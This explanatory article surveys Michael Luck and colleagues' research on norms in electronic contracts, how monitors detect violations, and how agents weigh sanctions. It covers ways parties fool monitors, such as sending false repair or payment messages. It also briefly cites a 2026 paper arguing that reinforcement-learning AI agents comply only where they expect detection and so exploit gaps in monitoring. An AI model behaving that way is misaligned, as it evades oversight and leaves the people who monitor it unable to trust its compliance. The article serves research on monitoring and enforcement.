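# Michael Luck's research on norm compliance, monitoring and enforcement in multi-agent systems

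## Norms and clauses in electronic contracts

Michael Luck is a computer scientist who studies software agents, which are programs that pursue goals and choose their own actions, often for a person or company. The University of Bristol appointed him Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost from 30 November 2026, after three years in the same post at the University of Sussex and 17 years before that at King's College London. From the late 2000s, he and colleagues including Simon Miles, Nir Oren, Sanjay Modgil and Felipe Meneguzzi studied how to govern agents with explicit rules that the agents can break.

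This work concerns open multi-agent systems, which agents built by different owners can join and leave. Nobody controls the internal workings of all these agents. An insurance broker's agent may have to deal with a garage's agent whose code the broker has never seen, and each acts for its own firm. To make such dealings more predictable, the researchers used norms, which are explicit rules on what an agent must, must not or may do. They put these norms in contracts, where businesses already keep them.

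Much of the work came out of the CONTRACT project, which the European Commission funded under its Sixth Framework Programme. In *Electronic Business Contracts between Services*, Miles, Oren and colleagues say the project aimed to develop frameworks and tools to build, verify and monitor business systems that run on contracts between organisations. An electronic contract is a machine-readable agreement whose clauses are norms on the parties. Small and large firms supplied the use cases. In *Case Studies for Contract-based Systems*, Jakob, Pěchouček and colleagues (2008) write that the approach depends on an explicit statement of each party's responsibilities that all parties agree to.

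In *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*, published the same year, Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues argue for automating contracts. They accept that a person can settle disputes when generic contracts are adequate and violations are rare. But when web services deal directly with each other, they think it desirable for software to handle the whole contract, including its violation.

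### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer who wants agents to respect a rule can either build the system so that the forbidden action is impossible (regimentation), or leave violations possible and then detect and respond to them (enforcement).

In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues chose enforcement over regimentation. They objected that regimentation drastically reduces agents' autonomy and admits only agents built to the right specification, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to be open. They also expected business agents to violate a norm when it suited them. Enforcement therefore needs the threat of a loss to discourage violations, and a way to observe what the agents do.

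Regimentation has limits in commerce. A trading platform can block a forbidden message, but it cannot make a garage finish a repair by Friday. A clause that requires the repair can only be enforced, which offers less certainty because the customer may receive a penalty payment and still have no working car.

Unlike a hard-coded constraint, a norm can be violated, so its designer has to decide what should follow a violation. Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen, introducing the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), quote an older complaint that specifications of computer systems often simply ruled out illegal behaviour, although designers needed to state what should happen when it occurred. More recently, *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that sanctions certain kinds of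 disobedience but also logs them as a signal for reforming the rules.

### The five parts of a norm

The CONTRACT model builds on an earlier framework, which López y López, Luck and d’Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, set out in full in 2005. In that framework a norm carried its goals, the agents it addressed, the agents who benefited, the context in which it applied, any exceptions, and the rewards and punishments attached to it. The model of Oren and colleagues is leaner. It moves punishment out of the norm and adds an explicit test for when the norm ends. A norm has five parts:

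- **Type**: obligation or permission.
- **Activation**: the test for when the norm comes into force.
- **Condition**: for an obligation, the test for whether the target is meeting it; for a permission, a statement of what the target may do.
- **Expiration**: the test for when the norm ceases to apply.
- **Target**: the agent or agents that the norm binds.

The condition may concern a state of the world, an action, or both together, in which case both must hold.

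A norm has separate tests for activation and expiration. Once activated, it stays in force until the expiration test succeeds, even if the facts that activated it no longer hold. In an example from Modgil and colleagues, a supplier notifies a buyer that goods are in stock, and within seven days the buyer must either cancel the order or accept it, in which case the buyer's finance department must pay. The obligation should not apply if the supplier is bankrupt. Modgil and colleagues put this exception in the expiration test because, if it were in the activation test instead, the buyer's side would remain bound if the supplier went bankrupt after the norm came into force, such as on the third day.

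A clause in a contract is an abstract norm. It contains variables, such as "Car", and binds nobody until the facts satisfy its activation test for particular values. This creates an instantiated norm, with those values filled in throughout its other parts. If a clause covers any car that arrives at a garage, three arrivals produce three instantiated norms, and each can be met or violated separately. López y López and colleagues had used "norm instance" to mean the copy of a norm that an agent makes for itself when it adopts the norm. In the 2008 model, by contrast, the instantiated norm exists as soon as the activation test succeeds, whatever its target decides to do about it.

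That independence separates a norm from a goal. In the 2005 framework, a goal is a situation the agent wishes to bring about, while a norm comes from outside and may conflict with the agent's goals. For example, a garage's agent may want to finish the most profitable jobs while a norm obliges it to finish a cheap one. An agent that reasons about norms can adopt a norm and still decide not to comply with it. It decides by weighing its own goals against the likely punishment or reward.

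Oren and colleagues treat a prohibition as an obligation with a negated condition rather than as a separate type of norm, so "must not do X" becomes "must see to it that X does not happen". The same test of violation then covers both. An engine manufacturer that is forbidden to fit parts from certain airlines has an obligation to keep its engines free of those parts, and it violates the norm as soon as that condition is false. Permissions work differently, because an agent that doesn't use a permission has not violated it.

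The project's papers differ somewhat on permissions. Miles and colleagues define a permission as an exception to a prohibition, and consider it meaningless to permit something that no rule forbids. In the five-part model, a permission is a basic type and does not depend on a prohibition. Anyone translating contracts between the two schemes would need to know which meaning the drafter intended.

### Roles, and the power to impose a norm

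Clauses apply to roles, and the contract assigns agents to the roles, so the same document can serve many pairs of firms. Roles can form a hierarchy. If "repairer" is the parent of "car repairer", the clauses that bind repairers also bind any agent in the role of car repairer. Formally, a contract document consists of a set of abstract norms, a set of roles, a mapping from roles to named agents, and the background knowledge needed to interpret the terms. The document is only a proposal, and its clauses have no force, until the parties agree to it.

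In *Electronic contracting in aircraft aftercare*, Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues (2008) divide the life of a contract into creation, maintenance of the document, fulfilment, management, and termination or renewal. They also distinguish the business parties, for whom the contract exists, from the administrative parties, agents that keep the document intact and ensure the contract has force.

Oren and colleagues consider it meaningless to treat norms apart from the society in which they operate. An entity called the imposer places a norm on a target, and the society must have granted the imposer the power to do so. A target that violates the norm can then be penalized, but it is free to ignore a norm from an imposer who lacks that power.

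However, the five parts do not include the imposer. This omission matters little in a contract, because the parties' agreement gives the clauses their force and the document can name who may claim a penalty. In the car insurance example, one clause permits the broker to demand a penalty if the repairer misses the deadline. The omission matters more for a norm from another source, such as a regulation that forms part of the contract's context, because the five parts do not record who issued it or with what authority.

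The model does not prescribe a response to violations, so a contract must specify any penalty as an additional norm, activated when another clause is violated. In an example from Oren and colleagues, one norm obliges drivers to park legally, and another obliges anyone who parks illegally to pay a fine. Logicians call the second norm a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only after a duty is breached.

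Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, had long struggled with such cases. One early proposal, which Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen trace to the logician Anderson, made the sanction part of the meaning of obligation:

O(p) = □(¬p → S)

A proposition p is obligatory if its falsity necessarily brings about the sanction S. Critics objected that many violations go unsanctioned, and Anderson replied that S need only mean that something bad had happened. Putting sanctions in separate clauses avoids this difficulty, because an obligation can then exist without a sanction, and a reader of the contract can see whether it has one.

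A clause that imposes a fine can itself be violated, so it may need a further clause to enforce it, and so on without end. López y López and colleagues had already noted this problem with their own enforcement norms, and they left it to whoever writes the norms to decide where to stop.

### A car repair, state by state

Oren and colleagues test their definitions on a simplified contract between Damage Secure, a car insurance broker, and a garage called Bob Repairs. Their printed formula for the repair clause does not match their explanation, because it puts the time limit in the expiration test, which would end the clause almost as soon as it began. The two clauses below follow their explanation.

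| Part | Repair clause | Fine clause |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation | Obligation |
| Activation | The car is at the repair shop | Bob Repairs is violating the repair clause |
| Condition | Fewer than seven days have passed since the contract began, or Bob Repairs has repaired the car | Bob Repairs has paid the fine |
| Expiration | Bob Repairs has repaired the car | Bob Repairs has paid the fine |
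| Target | Bob Repairs | Bob Repairs |

The model follows the contract through a series of normative states, NS0, NS1 and so on. Each state sorts the instantiated norms into those whose condition is true and those whose condition is false, and marks any whose expiration test has succeeded. To move to the next state, one carries over the existing norms, removes those that have expired, adds any that the new facts activate, and runs the tests again. Two definitions do most of the work:

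violated = the norm is an obligation, and its condition is false in this state

fulfilled = the norm expires in this state, and it is not violated in this state

NS0 is empty. In NS1 the car arrives, which instantiates the repair clause for that car. The seven days are not yet up, so the condition is true. Bob Repairs owes a repair but has violated nothing.

By NS3 the seven days have passed and the car is still unrepaired. The condition of the repair clause becomes false, so Bob Repairs is now violating it, which activates the fine clause. In NS4 the garage pays the fine. The fine clause expires with its condition true, so it counts as fulfilled. Paying the fine does not release the garage from the repair clause, which has not expired because the car remains unrepaired. In NS5 Bob Repairs repairs the car. The condition of the repair clause becomes true again, and the clause expires and also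 counts as fulfilled.

Applied strictly, the definitions have consequences that a drafter might not have intended. The seven days run from the start of the contract, not from the arrival of the car, so a car that arrived on the eighth day would put the garage in violation at once. The fine clause allows no time for payment. Its condition is false from the moment it comes into force, so Bob Repairs is violating it, too, between NS3 and NS4. No other clause deals with that violation, so it has no consequences under this contract. Small gaps like these are easy to miss in ordinary prose, and finding them before the parties sign is a good practical reason to write clauses formally.

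### What "fulfilled" means after a late repair

A clause ends as fulfilled if its condition is true when it expires, so a repair on the third day and a repair on the thirtieth both end with the clause fulfilled. The repair clause, as drafted, can never expire unfulfilled, because the repair that ends it also makes its condition true. If the garage never repairs the car, the clause stays in force indefinitely. Anyone checking whether Bob Repairs is punctual must therefore look through the earlier states for a violation.

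The expiration test also determines what the garage owes after the deadline. Oren and colleagues offer an alternative that changes only this one of the five parts, so that the repair clause expires when the garage has repaired the car or when the seven days have passed, whichever comes sooner. If the deadline passes without a repair, the clause is violated and expires in the same state. The fine clause still comes into force, but the garage no longer has to repair the car. The fine therefore replaces the repair, whereas under the original wording the garage owes the repair as well as a fine for lateness.

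The original wording assumes that a violation can end. According to Oren and colleagues, this sets their model apart from most deontic theories, in which a violated obligation stays violated. They also contrast it with a framework by Fornara and Colombetti in which a violation can occur only once. They defend the change on commercial grounds, arguing that because the norm remains in force while the garage is violating it, a contract can base penalties on how long the violation lasts, as many contracts for late work do.

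The two views are compatible. A permanent violation records that the garage has been in breach, while a temporary one shows whether it is in breach now. The series of normative states preserves both kinds of information, because the change at NS3 stays on the record after the repair.

In their later paper, Modgil and colleagues write that a party can return from violation to compliance with maintenance obligations, such as always driving on the left, but not with achievement obligations, such as paying for goods. A driver who strays to the right can return to the left, possibly many times in one journey. Their claim about achievement obligations is correct for their goods clause, which expires once the seven days are over and leaves no time to recover. It is incorrect for the car repair, an achievement obligation that Bob Repairs fulfils late, while the clause is still in force. Whether a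 party can recover from a violation therefore depends on how the drafter wrote the expiration test as well as on the kind of obligation.

The worked example takes the facts as given, but in practice Damage Secure and Bob Repairs may have different information about when the car arrived or whether the repair is complete. Oren and colleagues assume that each agent keeps its own account of which norms are in force, and acknowledge that these accounts can differ when agents cannot observe everything. They resolve this by having the contract state whose account is used to decide penalties.

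## How a monitor detects a violation

Suppose a contract obliges a buyer's finance department to pay a supplier within seven days. Someone has to report whether the money arrived, and both sides have a motive to lie. If the supplier makes the report, it can take the money, say nothing and get the finance department punished. If the finance department's own message announcing payment counts as proof, it can send the message without paying. Modgil and colleagues, who published their monitoring framework in 2009 and extended it in 2015, call the first abuse sanction imposition and the second sanction avoidance. They expect either to discourage firms from joining the system, because buyers may be punished for bills they have paid and suppliers may see buyers go unpunished for bills they haven't.

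They conclude from this example that the parties must agree on which facts count as meeting or violating each norm, and on whom they trust to observe and report those facts. If the parties agree only that money in the supplier's account counts as payment, a false message no longer helps the finance department, but the supplier can still deny that the money came. A source that both sides trust, such as a bank, therefore has to report whether it did.

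The first demand draws on the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y", in which collective agreement turns a plain fact, such as a deposit, into an institutional one, such as an obligation met. Modgil and colleagues add that recording the agreement leaves a party less room to contest a sanction in court.

### Observers, monitors and managers

The framework divides the work among observers, monitors and managers. Observers report whether particular facts hold or whether an agent has sent a particular message, but they do not interpret what they report. An observer can be a bank, a website or a person. A monitor, which is itself an agent, uses these reports to work out the status of each norm. It informs a manager of any violation, and the manager imposes the sanction. The monitor relies only on the outward behaviour of the agents it monitors.

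Modgil and colleagues also require the monitor to detect violations, explain them, and report when a norm comes into force and when it lapses. It must also tell agents what sanction they risk, since a threat deters only those who know about it. Its representation of norms must cover single tasks, continuing duties and joint action by several agents, and should work for contracts written in different formal languages.

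They keep two versions of each norm to meet the last requirement. The version in the contract states what an agent should bring about, such as a repaired engine, and the agent can plan towards that goal. Before monitoring starts, a component called the mapper translates this version into a transition network, a graph of the states the norm can be in, with arrows labelled by the observations that move it from one state to another. Each label also names the observer whose report counts, because one monitor may serve several contracts that depend on the same fact but specify different trusted sources for it.

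### From activation to expiry

The network has five states. Its arrows take their labels from the activation, condition and expiration tests of the five-part norm model.

| State | Obligation | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| S1, abstract | Binds nobody yet | Covers nobody yet |
| S2, activated | Has just come into force | Has just come into force |
| S3, violated | Condition is false | Target is not using it |
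| S4, not violated | Condition is true | Target is using it |
| S5, expired | No longer applies | No longer applies |

For permissions, the table follows the paper's definitions. Its printed algorithm and one of its examples swap S3 and S4.

The monitor runs a loop. It takes the next message from a queue, adds it to a store and compares the store with the arrows that leave each abstract norm. If an arrow matches, the monitor instantiates the norm by placing a copy of its network in S2, while the original stays in S1. The monitor then checks each copy already in force for a matching arrow out of its current state, trying arrows to S3 first, then S4, then S5. It notifies the manager of any change.

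The order of these checks affects the result. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic warden who finds a car on a yellow line between two and three in the afternoon must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving the scene. The obligation expires when the warden does either of these or leaves. If the warden leaves without doing either, the arrows to "violated" and "expired" match at the same moment. A monitor that checked for expiry first would move the norm straight from S4 to S5 and record it as fulfilled, whereas checking for violation first sends the norm through S3.

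The printed loop does not quite achieve this, because its instruction to stop searching ends only the search for arrows to one state. Read literally, the loop would move the warden's norm through S3 to S5 before sending any notice, and the manager would be notified only that the norm had expired. To avoid this, the monitor should report the violation before it looks for the next move.

A norm with a deadline changes status differently from a continuing duty. A norm with a seven-day deadline can stay in S4 all week and then, if nobody acts, pass through S3 to S5 as the week ends. Under the duty to drive on the left, a driver who sets out on the right takes the norm from S2 to S3 within the same tick of the clock, and it can then move between S4 and S3 until the journey ends. As with the late car repair, the final status does not show earlier violations, so a manager who wants to punish an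 hour of driving on the right has to act on the earlier notices.

Each network is independent of the others, so the parties can add or remove norms while the system is running. This independence is awkward for a clause that imposes a fine, because the violation of another clause triggers it and no outside observer reports that violation. The parties would have to either name the monitor itself as the observer of violations or write the facts of the breach into the fine clause.

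### Two ways to violate the goods clause

The labels on the arrows also supply the monitor's explanations. In the goods clause, let C mean that the buyer has cancelled the order, A that it has accepted, P that the supplier has received payment, and N that no more than seven days have passed since the supplier's notice. The condition is:

C ∨ (A ∧ P) ∨ N

The clause is in violation when this is false. By De Morgan's laws, an "or" is false when all of its parts are false, and an "and" is false when at least one of its parts is false:

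¬C ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬P) ∧ ¬N

An arrow carries a list of facts that must all hold, so the formula has to be multiplied out into separate lists:

(¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬N) ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬N)

Each bracket labels one arrow to S3. The first matches when the week has passed with no cancellation and no acceptance, and the second when it has passed with no cancellation and no payment. If the buyer accepted on the second day and the finance department never paid, only the second arrow matches, and the monitor can give the missing payment as the reason. The clause binds the buyer and the finance department jointly, and the manager can see from the label which of them failed to act.

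If both acceptance and payment are missing, both arrows match. The loop takes the first one it finds, so its explanation is true but incomplete. A monitor that listed every matching arrow would avoid this.

Before any simplification, the number of violation arrows is the product of the number of facts in each alternative. Here that is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, but a clause with ten alternatives of two facts each would have 1,024. A full list of matching arrows gives only the immediate reason for a violation, and tracing the causes behind it requires a wider record of events.

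### The aerospace prototype

Modgil and colleagues tried the framework on the aircraft aftercare case from the CONTRACT project. Engine manufacturers must provide airlines with working engines, and service sites at airports carry out the repairs. An airline may restrict where the parts come from, and the manufacturer passes these restrictions on to the service site by contract.

The prototype had a manufacturer called Rolling Royce, a service site called Heathhedge and two parts makers, Cmans and Loylands. An order from Rolling Royce activated three norms for Heathhedge. Heathhedge had to repair the engine within seven days, was forbidden to order parts for that engine from Cmans, and was permitted to order them from Loylands. The two norms on parts had no expiration test.

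The researchers programmed the firms, one observer and one monitor in AgentSpeak(L), a language for writing agents. The observer relayed every message the firms exchanged, and the monitor checked the norms once a second. The monitor's reports appeared on a screen instead of going to a manager. Each minute stood for a day, so a repair ordered at 13.00 with a seven-day deadline was due by 13.07. The researchers scripted four scenarios.

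| Scenario | What the observer reported | What the monitor concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At 13.04 Heathhedge sent a message that it had repaired the engine | Repair obligation fulfilled and expired |
| 2 | No such message by 13.08 | Repair obligation violated and expired |
| 3 | Heathhedge ordered a bearing from Cmans | Prohibition violated |
| 4 | Heathhedge ordered a bearing from Loylands | Permission used |

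The monitor reached the intended conclusion each time, so the design can run. The paper gives no figures for speed, the number of norms one monitor can handle, or errors when messages arrive late or not at all. The scenarios also do not show whether sanctions would have changed Heathhedge's behaviour, because a screen replaced the manager.

The monitor detects violations only after they happen. For later work, Modgil and colleagues proposed adding "danger" states to the networks. For example, if Loylands refused a request for a part, the monitor could warn that Heathhedge might miss its deadline or turn to Cmans.

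They also admit a weakness in their prototype's first scenario. Heathhedge's own message counts as the repair, so the site could leave the engine untouched, send the message and avoid the sanction. This is the same trick the finance department used, which they had warned against. The observer accurately reports that Heathhedge sent a message, but the parties have given it the wrong fact to observe. An inspector's report on the engine would be harder to fake, though it would cost more.

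The prototype also assumes that anything the observer does not report has not happened. A missing message about a genuine repair therefore makes an honest site look like a violator, while a missing report of an order to Cmans leaves a real violation undetected. A corrupt observer could hide a forbidden order by not reporting it, but would have to invent a message to hide a late repair.

### Trust in the observer

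In the framework, each fact has a single observer. If that observer is dishonest or faulty, the monitor has no second report to compare with the first. Modgil and colleagues reply that norms can bind observers and monitors too, and that others can watch them for violations. In their example, someone dealing with eBay has more reason to trust PayPal, which eBay then owned, as an observer if PayPal itself faces sanctions for misconduct.

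This starts a regress, because whoever checks PayPal's reports must also be trustworthy or have a checker of their own. In practice, the parties can stop at a bank or an auditor that has its own reasons to be honest, such as a licence it could lose. But that institution is outside the framework, which cannot guarantee its honesty. The parties can also use several observers. Modgil and colleagues cite a proposal by Daskalopulu, Dimitrakos and Maibaum (2002) that allows for fallible observers and combines their reports to find the most likely state of the contract. This helps as long as the observers don't share a motive to misreport or miss the same things.

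The agents could also check one another. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, design such a scheme for a website where agents post content. An agent pays one token to post, and an agent that checks a post earns tokens only if it finds a violation. If a share b of posts break the rules, the reward is 1/b tokens, so a check earns one token on average. The scheme avoids the regress by assuming that whoever finds a violation can produce evidence that others can verify in negligible time.

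When violations are accidental, and the agents are numerous and patient enough, the scheme has an approximate equilibrium in which agents check every post. When agents break the rules deliberately for gain, Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. If monitors caught every violation, nobody would attempt one. A monitor rewarded only for finding violations would then report none without checking, and agents could again gain by breaking the rules.

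Agents check only some posts, chosen at random. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad post that gets through is worth κ, where κ > 1. If agents check posts with probability 1 − 1/κ, a bad post gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth (1/κ) × κ = 1 on average, the same as a good one. With κ at 4, agents would check three-quarters of posts. The designer can make violations as rare as desired, but must raise the reward for finding them to match. If one post in a thousand is bad, the reward must be 1,000 tokens. In simulations, the distribution of tokens stayed close to its predicted level with as few as 1,000 agents.

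The scheme suits web posts because anyone can reread an abusive comment. Few of the other agents could inspect an engine in Heathhedge's workshop, so a repair contract would still need an observer both parties trust.

### Monitors that see only part of what happens

Even an honest monitor may lack the information to decide whether a norm was violated. In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout study monitors that cannot distinguish between certain histories of a system, and how to combine them to detect what each would miss alone. For example, one monitor might record when goods leave a warehouse and another when they arrive. Both records would be needed to work out how long delivery took.

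In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) keep the monitor as it is and change the norm. The monitor can check only a fixed set of yes-or-no conditions in each state of the system, and it groups together all histories that would give the same results. It reports a violation if every history in the group violates the norm, compliance if none does, and "undefined" if only some do.

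In the paper's example, the speed limit is 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. It can therefore identify a car at 80 as speeding, but it cannot distinguish a car at 70, which is breaking the limit, from one at 60, which is not. The method weakens the rule until the camera can enforce it, here by forbidding only speeds above 70. Every violation of the new rule also violates the old one, so nobody is punished unfairly, but drivers at 70 go unpunished. Among the enforceable rules with this property, the method picks the one that misses the fewest violations. The computation can take exponential time, and the paper gives reasons to think no method could avoid this.

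The repair message in the aerospace prototype fails the same test. The monitor wrongly detects a violation when a site repairs the engine but forgets to send the message, and misses a real one when a site falsely reports a repair. Weakening a rule is also harder to justify for a contract than for a traffic rule, because the two firms have already agreed what they owe each other.

Another approach, taken by Criado and Such (2015), is to reconstruct actions that the monitor did not observe, without changing the norm. They report that this significantly increases the number of violations and fulfilments the monitor detects. Because a reconstructed action is inferred, a contract would need to state whether an inference is enough to justify a penalty.

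Observation also costs money, which was not a concern in the aerospace prototype because its one observer saw every message. In *Selective Norm Monitoring*, Criado and Such have the monitor choose which agents to watch, and again find a significant increase in the violations detected. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado also has the monitor choose which resources to deploy. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, two of whom co-wrote the original framework, study in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* where to place monitors on a limited budget when each can see only part of the domain.

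Agents that learn where the gaps in monitoring are can exploit them. *Norms at a Price* (2026), a paper on AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, argues that if each agent complies only when it expects detection, compliance across the system will be about as good as the weakest channel of observation. The paper doesn't test this experimentally, but the reasoning applies equally to a service site that knows its telephone orders go unrecorded.

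*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists cases in recent systems where a monitor cannot establish the order in which different agents acted. Such a monitor could not apply the traffic warden's norm, which depends on whether the warden posted the notice before leaving.

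## Why an agent would comply, and what sanctions do

A monitor relies on behaviour, so it cannot tell why an agent has complied. For example, Heathhedge, the service site in the aerospace prototype, must not order parts from Cmans. Its agent might avoid Cmans only because Loylands is cheaper, and so match the norm by coincidence. Its programmers might have removed every instruction that could place an order with Cmans, so that it cannot break the norm. Or, if Cmans is cheaper, the agent might compare the saving on a bearing with the penalty and choose to comply.

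These agents respond differently when circumstances change. If Cmans halves its prices, an agent that was only looking for the cheapest bearing starts ordering from it and violates the norm. An agent with no instruction for ordering from Cmans keeps complying, even if nobody else has the bearing and an aircraft is stuck on the ground. Only an agent that weighs the consequences responds to the size of the penalty.

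López y López, Luck and d’Inverno (2004), in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, specified how an agent could do this weighing. An agent's motivations determine how important its goals are. Before deciding on a norm, the agent works out which goals compliance would hinder, which the reward would help and which the punishment would hinder. It then accepts or rejects the norm and revises its goals, adding those that accepted norms require and dropping any that conflict with them and those that the rewards will achieve anyway. It also drops the goals that punishments for rejected norms will hinder, so it accepts a punishment in advance. For example, a garage that decides to miss a deadline and pay the fine immediately gives up whatever it had planned to buy with the money.

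Similarly, an agent joins a society if the goals that membership would help are at least as important as those that its new duties would hinder. López y López and colleagues specified the model formally and left its implementation to later work. They assumed that punishment always follows a violation, although they recognised that an agent might escape it.

### Adding goals and suppressing plans

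*Norm-Based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents* (Meneguzzi and Luck, 2009) adds norms to AgentSpeak(L), the language of the aerospace prototype. A BDI agent has beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to). It picks plans from a library, where each plan has a trigger, a test for whether it suits the situation, and a list of steps. When the agent accepts an obligation, it gains plans to meet it, and when it accepts a prohibition, it suppresses the plans that would breach it.

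Suppose Heathhedge's agent has two plans for obtaining a bearing, one that orders from Cmans and one that orders from Loylands. When the agent accepts an obligation to send the manufacturer a report whenever an engine arrives, it adds a plan triggered by an engine's arrival, whose only step is to adopt the goal of sending the report. It then accepts the prohibition on ordering from Cmans, searches its library for plans that include such an order, and suppresses the one it finds. The next time it needs a bearing, it can use only the Loylands plan.

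The agent makes these changes while it is running, which suits an open system where it may take on a new contract at any time. But once it has accepted a norm, it cannot choose to break it. If Loylands runs out of bearings, the agent cannot get one, however small the penalty for going to Cmans.

### Choosing which norms to violate

Meneguzzi and Luck were among those who later tried to give the agent that choice. In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues object that preventing an agent from using parts of its plan library limits its autonomy more than the norms require. In their ν-BDI model, norms include constraints on the details of an action, so a norm can exclude some ways of carrying out a plan and leave the rest available.

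In their flood example, when the water in a high-risk area reaches a medium level, the agent's plan is to isolate the area, evacuate everyone to another and reroute traffic. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires traffic to go through one of the next three areas by number. Suppose area 2 is flooding, and areas 3 and 6 are unsafe. The agent keeps its plan but marks any version that sends people to area 3 or 6 as a violation. Evacuating people to area 4 and sending traffic through area 5 would satisfy both norms. If the agent had instead suppressed every plan that could breach the prohibition, it would have lost the evacuation plan altogether.

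In each cycle of reasoning, the agent updates its beliefs, works out which norms are in force, finds the plans that fit the situation and marks each with the violations it would cause. If no compliant plan would achieve the goal, the agent can violate selected norms, adding violations step by step instead of ignoring all the norms at once. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), a longer treatment by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, also allows an agent to violate a norm because doing so has higher utility, meaning the agent values the outcome more.

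The 2015 model assumes that actions always succeed, so the agent predicts violations only from the intended effects of its actions. The agent would treat an evacuation to area 4 as compliant even if the buses were likely to get stuck on the way.

### The train ticket

In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026), Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues compare these approaches with several others and with their own. They want an agent that can add steps to a plan in order to comply, violate a norm knowingly, and change plans because of a norm's consequences. They also want the method to work on existing BDI platforms without modification.

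| Approach | Adds steps to comply | Violates knowingly | Norms affect choice of plan | Works on unmodified platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck (2009) | No | No | Only by suppressing plans | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The 2026 method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2009 agent does gain goals from obligations, but the first "No" is probably there because a new goal is separate from the agent's existing plans. A passenger's agent, for example, needs to fit buying a ticket into its plan for the journey, before it boards the train.

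Winikoff and colleagues turn each norm into a goal with three plans: violate the norm, comply with it, or do nothing because it doesn't apply. In their example, an agent going to work can walk if the distance is short, drive if it has a car, share a ride or take the train. Train passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine. The developer links the train plan to the norm's goal at the point where the agent can buy a ticket. The agent then considers the costs of the ticket and the fine when choosing how to travel, as well as when deciding whether to buy a ticket.

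They give a shared ride a cost of 3, driving 2, a ticket 1 and the expected fine 1.5. The agent prefers faster options and uses cost to choose between equally fast ones. If it values sustainability, it treats the train as being as fast as a car. It also multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values spending on the public good.

An agent that doesn't value sustainability drives, or shares a ride if it has no car. An agent that values sustainability but has no car takes the train. It buys a ticket if its factor is 0.5, because any factor below 1.5 keeps the adjusted ticket price below the expected fine. With a factor of 2, the adjusted price is higher than the expected fine, so the agent travels without a ticket. If the agent has a car, and driving costs less than both the adjusted ticket price and the expected fine, it drives, though it would have taken the train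 without the norm.

The example also lists loss of reputation as a consequence of travelling without a ticket, but the printed rules for comparing options use only speed and cost, so losing reputation doesn't deter agents in this implementation.

The method has trouble with prohibitions on a situation, such as being on a train without a ticket, because BDI platforms do not look far enough ahead to identify which plans would lead there. Winikoff and colleagues suggest instead prohibiting the action that leads to the situation, such as boarding without a ticket. They have tried the method only on small examples and have not measured how much it slows an agent down. Unlike the 2009 approach, the method cannot yet take on new norms while the agent is running, which is a serious gap for an agent that signs contracts as it goes.

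### When a sanction deters

The expected fine of 1.5 combines the size of the fine with the chance of getting one. It helps to separate them. As an illustration, suppose a violation gains an agent 12 and the sanction costs it 30. If p is the chance that a violation leads to the sanction, a purely self-interested agent expects 12 − 30p from violating the norm and 0 from complying. It therefore complies when:

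30p > 12, or p > 40%

At a 30% chance of punishment, the agent still expects to gain 3 from each violation. If punishment were certain, as in the 2004 model, any sanction above 12 would deter it. In the 30% calculation, the agent keeps the 12 even when it is sanctioned. If it had to hand back the 12 as well, the chance of punishment needed to deter it would fall to 12/42, or about 29%.

Wrongful sanctions weaken the incentive, because an agent that complies may suffer the penalty anyway. Let q be the chance of this. The agent now expects to lose 30q by complying, so it complies only when:

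30(p − q) > 12, or p − q > 40%

If q is 10%, p has to exceed 50%. If p is only 45%, which would have been enough without the errors, the agent expects to lose 1.5 by violating the norm and 3 by complying, so it does better by violating it.

With the same error rates, a larger sanction, above about 34.3, would deter the agent, but an honest agent would then expect to lose more than 3.4 and should refuse to sign if the contract is worth less than that to it. No sanction deters if the monitor is as likely to report a violation when an agent has complied as when it hasn't. Both abuses that Modgil and colleagues described therefore weaken deterrence, since a supplier that denies receiving payment raises q and a buyer that fakes a payment message lowers p.

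### Punishment among peers

The calculation leaves out what an agent loses by punishing another. In a contract a manager imposes the sanction, but a file-sharing network may have no manager, in which case its users must punish each other and bear that loss themselves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) and proposed metanorms, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish a violation.

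In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (2015), Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues reran and modified Axelrod's simulation. It has 20 agents, each with boldness and vengefulness scores between 0 and 1. In each round, an agent gets four opportunities to violate the norm, each with its own chance that a violation will be seen. The agent violates the norm if its boldness exceeds that chance. Vengefulness is the probability that an agent punishes a violation it sees.

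| Event | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Violating the norm | +3 to the violator |
| Harm from a violation | −1 to each other agent |
| Receiving a punishment | −9 |
| Punishing another agent | −2 |
| Receiving a punishment for not punishing | −9 |
| Punishing another agent for not punishing | −2 |

Several agents can punish the same violation, so the expected punishment can be large even when each agent is unlikely to see the violation. If each of the 19 other agents has a 10% chance of seeing a violation and punishes half of those it sees, and the violator loses 9 each time it is punished, its expected loss is 19 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 9 = 8.55, compared with a gain of 3 from the violation.

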